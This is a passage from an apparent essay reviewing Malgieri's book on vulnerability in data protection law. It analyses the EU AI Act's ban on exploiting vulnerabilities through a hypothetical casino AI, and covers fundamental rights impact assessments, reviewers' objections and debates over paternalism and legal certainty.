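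Article 7(2)(h) gives nobody a right. Galli and Novelli note that it only guides the Commission, but suggest that courts could also use it to interpret what counts as high-risk. Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, thinks it offers little help in interpreting the ban in Article 5. A ban requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a system exploits people, whereas the Commission's list depends on how much more a system affects some groups than others. According to the blog post, the ban is also narrower because companies must be able to foresee what it forbids. This is a fair reason for a closed list, but it is hard to foresee what "specific social or economic situation" covers.

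### Gambling offers for an addicted adult

Suppose an online casino uses an AI system to decide when to send customers free bets. One customer is a 40-year-old engineer with a good salary, no debts and a gambling addiction. The system's data show that he bets most heavily when an offer arrives after midnight, soon after a loss, so it sends him offers at those times.

These offers may well distort his behaviour and cause him serious harm. But Article 5(1)(b) applies only if his vulnerability is due to one of the listed causes. According to the blog post, this leaves out gamblers and people with other addictions, because the Act borrows its definition of disability from a 2019 directive, which requires a long-term impairment that interacts with barriers to hinder someone's participation in society. This is too categorical, because gambling disorder is a recognised psychiatric diagnosis and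 a severe, lasting case might fit the definition. Still, someone would have to prove that the engineer's case fits, even though he goes to work every day.

The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, help the engineer only a little. Holla's *The AI Act explained*, a law firm's summary, reports that they also define disability as a long-term impairment. Their examples of banned systems include a toy robot that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges and may cause addiction, among other harms. The guidelines therefore recognise addiction as a harm, but it is still not one of the listed causes of vulnerability. They also accept that over-indebtedness may count as a specific economic situation. The engineer's position under the ban would thus improve once he had gambled away his savings and borrowed more, when much of the harm had already happened.

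Article 5(1)(a) might apply instead. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm. The casino would reply that it made an honest offer and only timed it cleverly.

The meaning of "exploits" is also unclear. Galli and Novelli compare an advertising system that identifies people short of money and shows them payday loans with a health system that recommends expensive treatment because it ignores what patients can afford. Both do harm, but only the advertising system uses information about the vulnerability. The casino's system falls between the two. It may contain no label for addiction, only a pattern linking late offers to large bets. If the ban covered only systems that explicitly identify addiction, a casino could avoid liability by never looking for it.

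Regulators would struggle to find such cases anyway. Bello y Villarino argues that public authorities cannot examine every system that might exploit someone, and uses an Australian study of online betting adverts as an illustration. The harm to each person may also be small even when the total is large. He therefore wants private lawsuits to guide regulators, and takes Spain's *Usury Repression Act* (1908) as a model. Under that law, courts cancel the interest on grossly expensive loans, and a lender that has three contracts annulled must also pay a fine. For gambling, a regulator could use a series of successful claims to decide what to investigate.

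The GDPR applies more easily to the engineer's case, partly because an authority would not have to prove that the offers materially distorted his behaviour or caused significant harm. The casino knows far more about his habits than he knows about its methods, and the risk to him is high, so he meets the book's test for vulnerability without belonging to any listed group. Exploiting his compulsion is also hard to reconcile with fairness, understood as good faith. If the casino infers the addiction, it is probably processing health data, which requires explicit consent or another exception.

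However, the AI Act's ban is stronger where it applies. It also covers the company that sells the timing system, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €20 million or 4% for a breach of the GDPR's principles. Fairness is a vaguer standard, though Malgieri has since tried to give it more structure. According to Universiteit Leiden's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI* (2025), he argues in a second 2025 paper that fairness duties should be directly proportional to power asymmetries. Under that rule, a casino with millions of detailed profiles would owe its customers more than a corner betting shop would.

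### Vulnerable to the company or to the machine?

Rebrean and Malgieri (2025) in effect extend the book's work on the GDPR to the AI Act. In *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*, they try to bring together the Act's scattered references to vulnerability. Universiteit Leiden describes their proposal as a multi-layered framework, drawn from vulnerability theory, that could guide the Act's bans, its requirements for high-risk systems and its enforcement.

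*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing how very large online platforms affect fundamental rights, builds on their work. It defines vulnerability as a heightened risk to fundamental rights arising from "power-imbalanced dependencies". Personal and structural resilience, such as savings or a good support service, can change the risk. The toolkit contrasts this with the Commission's narrower notion, which is susceptibility to influence over a person's behaviour or decisions.

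The two notions roughly match the book's two types of vulnerability. The Commission's notion resembles processing-based vulnerability because it concerns how people decide, whereas the toolkit's also covers harm that does not depend on the victim's choices. For example, a recruitment system that rejects disabled applicants because of gaps in their employment history can harm them without influencing their behaviour. Susceptibility makes sense as the test for a ban on distorting behaviour, but it would be a poor guide to the Act's other provisions.

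Galli and Novelli object that the power relations in the Act would exist without AI, since people depend on a welfare office whether a clerk or a computer decides their claim. In their view, vulnerability is inherent in all interaction between humans and AI, and its degree depends on the system's design. They examine the system's purpose, where people use it, how autonomous it is, how it communicates and how it looks. For example, a therapy chatbot that imitates empathy may make users dependent on it even if they were not isolated or ill before.

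The Act deals with this partly through Article 50, which requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. Galli and Novelli doubt that disclosure is enough, and note that companies have reason to dislike it. They cite a 2019 marketing study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot that disclosed its identity before the conversation made about 80% fewer sales. That drop also suggests that disclosure does change how people respond.

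Galli and Novelli propose bringing their view into Article 5 by treating an interaction with AI as a "specific social situation". They take the idea from sociology, where a social situation is an encounter with its own roles, rules and goals. On this reading, the engineer's exchanges with the casino's system could themselves make him vulnerable, and he would not need to prove a disability.

This reading would close the gap, but it is strained. Recital 29 describes people's circumstances in society, such as extreme poverty, not encounters with a machine. If every use of AI counted, the word "specific" would add little. The reading would not ban all AI, because a ban would still require exploitation, distorted behaviour and significant harm. But a court would probably hesitate to impose the Act's highest fines based on a sociological meaning that few companies could have foreseen. Malgieri's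 approach is safer here, because it locates vulnerability in the relationship between a person and an organisation, and the law can impose duties on the organisation. It is less useful for attachment to a chatbot, where the design itself may create the dependence.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act's counterpart to the DPIA is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers to complete one before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

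The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system. It must then identify the categories of people and groups this use is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

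The blog post states that deployers must analyse human vulnerabilities in this assessment, but Article 27 does not mention them. Galli and Novelli explain that the European Parliament wanted deployers to assess the effect on marginalised people and vulnerable groups, but the final text dropped the reference. They think it could return through the AI Office's guidance. Even if there is no such guidance, a deployer can hardly identify the specific risks to a group without asking whether some members would suffer more than others.

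Listing vulnerable groups one by one is also not enough. Galli and Novelli criticise the ban in Article 5 for ignoring how vulnerabilities combine, as they do for a child living in poverty. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) apply a similar concern to the FRIA, which they examine through vulnerability and intersectionality, the idea that forms of disadvantage interact, according to ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT & Trinity College Dublin Researchers Publish Study on Fundamental Rights* (2025). Luna's layers would suit this analysis because one layer of vulnerability can trigger others.

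Many deployers will need both a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Where a DPIA already meets one of the requirements of Article 27 of the AI Act, the FRIA complements it, so the deployer need not start again. A DPIA covers only the processing of personal data, but any controller may have to carry one out. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) find that the EU's digital laws are well targeted individually but create significant complexity together.

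The FRIA's narrower reach excludes two of the book's own examples. The delivery platform's system for assigning work may be high-risk, but the platform is a private company that provides no public service, so it doesn't need a FRIA. The casino doesn't need one either, because timing gambling offers is not on the high-risk list. In both cases, the DPIA could still reveal the problem.

The timetable also favours the GDPR. The original bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The rules for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new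 date as 2 December 2027 and explains that the postponement covers the part of the Act containing the FRIA.

The same regulation added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The blog post had listed victims of gender-based violence among the people Article 5 overlooked, and the regulation describes such images as violence "in particular" against women. The ban on such images covers the practice itself, so nobody has to prove that a victim belongs to a vulnerable group. Legislators could protect the engineer in the same way, by banning AI systems that time gambling offers to exploit compulsive betting.

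## What objections has the book met, and how did reviewers judge it?

Five reviewers recommend the book, for different reasons. Chng (2023), a technology lawyer in Singapore writing in *Book Review*, finds it readable enough for students and useful as a reference for lawyers who handle sensitive data. Chng especially likes that Malgieri follows the steps of a DPIA to analyse layers of vulnerability. Infantino (2023), in *Gianclaudio Malgieri, Vulnerability and Data Protection Law*, calls the book a must-read for private lawyers interested in new technology, and the review's abstract describes its logic as clear and its style as accessible. Faisal calls it a must-read for anyone who interacts with the digital environment, which overstates the likely audience for a £90 monograph. Faisal mainly values the account of power, because it explains when an employer or a platform has more power than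 the person it deals with.

Winau recommends the book to academic readers and thinks it could also influence practice, since it addresses ineffective consent and risk assessments done only as a formality. In *Centering the Vulnerable through Data Protection* (2025), Skinner-Thompson writes for American lawyers, who tend to find data protection bureaucratic, and praises Malgieri for showing how such a dry regulation could protect people against subordination. That review was unlikely to be hostile because it appeared in Jotwell, which is subtitled "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)".

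Faisal and Winau also list gaps in the book. Much of the stronger criticism comes from Malgieri himself, who devotes chapter 8 to the limits of the approach, and from scholars who distrust the idea of vulnerability in consumer law generally.

### Does protection take away people's choices?

Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* that outsiders who classify people as vulnerable may reinforce paternalism and undermine those people's autonomy. A law that classifies people this way may end up making decisions for them.

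Chng, Faisal, Winau and Skinner-Thompson do not mention any reply to this charge in the book, but Malgieri's theory contains most of a reply. Its duties mainly constrain controllers. A hospital that explains its privacy notice aloud, or an insurer that audits its scoring, does not take away anyone's choices. Malgieri and Niklas reserve consent by a representative for people who lack legal capacity, so a 78-year-old with a poor memory would still decide for herself whether to wear a watch that tracks her location.

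The charge is harder to answer where vulnerability makes consent invalid. The controller can often rely on another legal ground, such as a task in the public interest, and the vulnerable person then can't prevent the processing by refusing consent. If a research hospital doubts that a seriously ill patient's consent is valid, she could end up with less control over her records than a healthy volunteer. She can object afterwards, but she has to explain her situation. Malgieri reads the fairness principle as restraining the hospital whichever ground it uses, but the hospital then makes the first judgment about what is fair to her.

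Infantino and Crea (2025), in *Digital Vulnerability for All*, defend vulnerability-based law against the same accusation of paternalism. They point out that civil-law systems have long limited people's freedom to protect their dignity, and that all consumer law is paternalistic to some extent. This is true, but the existence of paternalistic rules doesn't justify adding more. Their better argument is that treating unequal parties as equals produces more inequality. The delivery worker who could lose shifts by refusing has little choice, so a rule that disregards her consent barely reduces her freedom. This argument works well for employees but less well for the patient, who may have understood everything and wanted to take part.

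### If everyone is vulnerable, who gets the protection?

Goanta writes in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* that "if anyone is vulnerable online, that means nobody is vulnerable." Malgieri anticipates this objection. According to Faisal, he accepts that everyone is vulnerable in a universal sense, but argues that the GDPR protects only "particularly vulnerable" people, who can be identified partly by a significant power imbalance.

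This leaves the difficulty of deciding what counts as "significant". Faisal's examples of unequal relationships include governments and citizens, platforms and users, healthcare providers and patients, and service providers and consumers. Nearly everyone is on the weaker side of several of these in any given week. Whether someone counts as vulnerable therefore depends mostly on the second condition, high risk, and the book sets no threshold for it.

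*Vulnerability and Digital Market Law* (2025), a post on the blog Transformative Private Law, criticizes what it calls the "buzzword effect". It counts 25 mentions of vulnerability in the AI Act, more than either of the earlier counts, and finds little overall logic in them. It argues that people apply the word to nearly every kind of disadvantage, usually without a way to distinguish degrees of vulnerability or explain which groups merit special protection. In *Consumer Vulnerability*, Grochowski (2025) similarly warns that unresolved ambiguities could undermine the concept as a tool for analysis and a guide to policy.

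Neither is a critique of Malgieri's book, and the complaint about degrees applies more to legislators than to him. Luna's layers come with measures of likelihood and severity, so Malgieri can at least explain why one person is more vulnerable than another. The post calls vulnerability inadequate as a standalone test of who deserves protection, but useful as a critical lens because it shows how much consumers differ and draws attention to non-financial interests.

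Applying Malgieri's concept of vulnerability can invalidate consent or stop data processing altogether, although he describes it in similarly modest terms, as a "heuristic tool" for interpreting the GDPR. A company facing those consequences can fairly ask for a clearer definition than a critical lens provides.

Goanta argues that legal certainty suffers if duties vary from person to person on the basis of opaque assessments, because businesses cannot know what they must do to comply and consumers cannot know what protection they have. Lower courts in the member states would have to settle these questions case by case, and their rulings would diverge. Goanta compares this with good faith, which Malgieri's idea of fairness draws on. Roman law introduced good faith gradually as a defence against fraud or duress. It corrects unjust results but makes the law somewhat less predictable.

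A decent reply is that the GDPR offers little certainty to lose. Controllers already have to decide what is "fair" and which risks are "high", and an account of vulnerability gives them a basis for doing so. Still, each new factor gives courts more to disagree about, and the national lists for impact assessments show that authorities already disagree about vulnerability.

Some critics would rather reform the average-consumer standard. Goanta suggests *Compass Banca* as a more practical starting point. Ferretti (2025), in *The Consumer Image under EU law*, finds the recent proposals on vulnerability "overly complex, and politically questionable", and would instead treat the average consumer as someone of bounded rationality who is always liable to be vulnerable. Courts would then have a single standard without degrees of vulnerability, which would be simpler to apply and would help with manipulative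 design. But it would do little for a patient with HIV, because a data leak would harm her however well she reasons.

### Presuming that everyone online is vulnerable

Infantino and Crea draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty, arguing that the law should presume everyone online is vulnerable because hardly anyone understands the digital infrastructure they depend on. A company could rebut the presumption in exceptional cases, for example if the person is a skilled computer scientist. The law would also presume that people in protected categories are "hyper-vulnerable". Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, offers a precedent. It required its members in 2019 to recognise the structural vulnerability of all consumers, and added measures for hyper-vulnerable consumers in 2021.

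In practice, this approach differs from Malgieri's in who has to prove whether a user is vulnerable. If a man accepts a fitness app's terms without reading them, Malgieri's test requires someone to show a significant imbalance and a high risk before he gets special protection. Infantino and Crea would treat him as vulnerable as soon as he logs in, unless the app's maker shows otherwise. They argue that this improves legal certainty, since nobody needs to check whether a particular user is vulnerable. It would create no new duties for ordinary online sellers, only a stricter interpretation of existing ones, including the duty in Article 24 of the GDPR to take measures that fit the risk.

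Infantino and Crea's proposal also covers abuse between individuals. They describe the boxer Imane Khelif, who faced a wave of online abuse about her gender during the 2024 Paris Olympics. Khelif won the gold medal and filed a legal complaint, which prompted an investigation in France. People don't usually think of an Olympic champion as vulnerable, yet she could do little against millions of insults. Infantino and Crea conclude that users owe each other a duty of care, in proportion to their ability to foresee and prevent harm. Malgieri's test compares a data subject with a controller, so it fits the platform's role in this case much better than that of the users who insulted her.

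But even if everyone is presumed vulnerable, the main dispute is then over who is hyper-vulnerable. To decide this, Infantino and Crea fall back on protected categories, the kind of label Malgieri set out to avoid. They admit that automatic classification can be stereotypical, and reply that either side may disprove it. In court, that would give a company a reason to investigate a disabled customer's life to show that she copes well. Malgieri's threshold is vaguer, but under it the company would face most of the questions.

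### Individuals or groups?

Chng reports that in chapter 8 Malgieri addresses another concern, that an overly individualistic approach can underestimate the structural and collective sources of vulnerability. According to Winau, Malgieri answers that his reading focuses on the individual but relies on an analysis of structures and situations.

That answer is incomplete. Suppose an insurer's software adds €4 a month to premiums in a poor district. The extra €4 doesn't put any one resident at high risk, so an assessment that considers residents individually may find nothing wrong, although the district as a whole pays a great deal. Malgieri and Santos's later framework helps here because it takes into account how many people are affected. The data subject's own tools, consent and objection, help much less because each resident would have to notice the €4 and care enough to complain.

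Goanta adds that attention to individual vulnerability can displace measures that protect groups systematically. She argues that children, people with addictions and people with low digital literacy will always need such safeguards. EU law already contains many of them. Faisal lists several, including special rules for asylum seekers, victims of trafficking and participants in clinical trials, and criticises the book for considering only a few specific ethical and legal standards.

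Winau would have liked Malgieri to analyse the GDPR's aim of protecting fundamental rights both as individual entitlements and as common values. This analysis might have given Malgieri a legal basis for treating the insurer's surcharge as a wrong to the district.

### How can a controller find vulnerable people without spying on them?

A controller may not know that it is processing vulnerable people's data, a problem that Chng also finds in chapter 8. Trying to find out creates the same danger as testing the debt-advice app's clients for depression, and the controller would probably misjudge many people. Goanta argues that nobody can predict a person's susceptibility accurately enough to justify individual legal consequences.

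Winau reports that Malgieri's solution is to assess situations rather than individuals. For example, an undertaker can assume that visitors to its website are grieving without testing any of them.

Chapter 8's questions about targeting, knowledge of vulnerabilities and power fit this solution well, because a controller can answer them without learning anything new about its customers. If the undertaker's site noticed hesitation and responded with a more expensive coffin, answering the question about knowledge would reveal the practice. The question about power is weaker because, in Faisal's wording, it depends on whether controllers believe they have such power, and a company has every reason to understate it.

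The solution works less well for a service that everyone uses. A search engine is always likely to be dealing with somebody vulnerable, so it can infer very little from the situation. Infantino and Crea think that large platforms, which have the opportunity to know their users, have a greater duty to identify the most vulnerable among them, and they cite Malgieri's book for similar observations. This is in tension with Winau's account, but perhaps the two are compatible if a platform need not collect anything new but may not ignore what it already infers. In that case, the casino that has learned when an addicted customer bets most could not claim to be unaware of the addiction.

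Martinez Pandiani and colleagues show how hard the problem is in practice. A journalist asked the lead author to analyse a year of videos from a very successful Dutch family YouTube channel, to support stricter rules on making money from children's lives. The journalist wanted to know how often the children appeared, what emotions they showed and how many scenes involved partial nudity. But to find this out, software would have to scan the children's faces and bodies again and turn them into a new dataset. They call this the "protection paradox", meaning that efforts to protect vulnerable people through data can expose them further.

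The team went ahead with part of the request, counting appearances, but paused to examine its own choices before running the analysis. It widened the sample to four channels to avoid focusing on one family. It decided to detect whether any child is in a frame without identifying which child, to run the software only on local servers, and not to publish screenshots or channel names.

These choices resemble Malgieri's preference for situations over individuals, and they show its drawback. Evidence that some child is on screen cannot reveal that a girl works far more than her brother. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues acknowledge this loss, but thought that the evidence did not justify creating a biometric archive of minors. Audits of the debt-advice app would face the same difficulty, because auditors cannot check whether poorer clients get worse recommendations without knowing who is poor.

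Malgieri is better off treating the paper as support, although it can look like an attack on him. It argues that the figure of "the vulnerable data subject" can hide how particular data practices expose people, and that writing vulnerability into law encourages thresholds and checklists. These are objections to fixed labels, which Malgieri also rejects. The paper's section on the GDPR reads the fairness principle as requiring researchers to counter power imbalances and to weigh a project's benefits against its harms, even if they then abandon it. It cites his work on fairness and his article with Niklas in support.

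### How much can one recital support?

A critic can reasonably doubt that the legislators meant a single word in recital 75 to support a theory. Malgieri and González Fuster concede that EU data protection law mentions the vulnerable data subject only incidentally. According to Skinner-Thompson, Malgieri knows his reading is "aggressive (albeit textually strong)".

The reply is that Malgieri's reading draws on much more than the word. Chng notes that the book also draws on the special protection of children in Articles 8 and 12, and Skinner-Thompson mentions the GDPR's stricter treatment of sensitive data. Faisal calls the method teleological, meaning that Malgieri interprets the provisions by their purpose.

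The risk-based approach is Malgieri's strongest support, because controllers would have to assess the severity of risks even without recital 75. This answers the objection, but a sceptic may then ask what the concept of vulnerability adds if controllers must assess risk anyway. It gives them a method. "Risk to rights and freedoms" is abstract, and a controller who looks for layers of vulnerability and imbalances of power knows where to start. Claiming that vulnerability offers a method is more modest than claiming to have found a new legal subject in the GDPR, and easier to defend.

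### A list or a definition?

Legislators could settle part of the argument by amending the law. They could list vulnerable categories, as the AI Act's ban on exploitation does, but the list would have the gaps that the gambler's case exposed. According to Winau, Malgieri instead argues for a general definition of vulnerability, with constantly updated guidelines that specify the factors and suitable safeguards. Skinner-Thompson reports Malgieri's view that an amendment could capture such a flexible concept without depriving it of force and meaning.

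Winau objects that the book offers no wording for the definition. This matters because the dispute over inflation is largely about wording. A definition requiring "significant imbalance and high risk" would be narrow, but changing "and" to "or" would make it very wide. The guidelines could not correct a bad choice, since they do not bind courts. It would also be hard for authorities to keep them "constantly updated", given that WP29's guidelines on impact assessments date from 2017.

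The Mercosur rules that Infantino and Crea describe combine the two options. They define hyper-vulnerable consumers as people with aggravated vulnerability, then name causes such as age, mental condition and economic circumstances. Infantino and Crea add that Spain is so far the only European country with specific rules on the subject, which it introduced in a 2022 law on consumers in situations of social and economic vulnerability.

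The EU may change consumer law before it changes data protection law. The European Commission has accepted that the provisions on average and vulnerable consumers "may need to be further clarified or amended" for digital markets. In its report *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), the think tank CERRE expected the proposal for a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of that year. A new definition of vulnerable consumers would not change the GDPR, but lawyers have borrowed from consumer law before.

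### Are children a third kind of data subject?

Faisal asks whether the book's two figures, the average and the vulnerable data subject, leave room for children. Children grow up slowly and may spend many years in a significant power imbalance, so they may always count as vulnerable. If they are a separate category, controllers might need different groups of settings for children and vulnerable adults. Faisal finds that the book does not discuss this.

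The GDPR's text gives the idea some support. When an online service relies on consent, Article 8 protects a 12-year-old because of her age, and nobody has to prove an imbalance or a high risk. Adults have no similar protection. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues observe, however, that vulnerability varies widely even among children, depending on privilege and on the decisions of parents and platforms. A girl whose family films its daily life for a million subscribers, for example, has a problem that her classmates don't have, and the person whose permission the law relies on may be the one filming her.

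Age therefore works well as a trigger for a few fixed rules, and controllers can use Malgieri's layers for everything else. A controller would first treat every child as vulnerable, then ask what makes a particular situation worse. This would not require a third kind of data subject, but Malgieri would have to accept one label, at least as a starting point. Faisal's summary of the book suggests that he already does.
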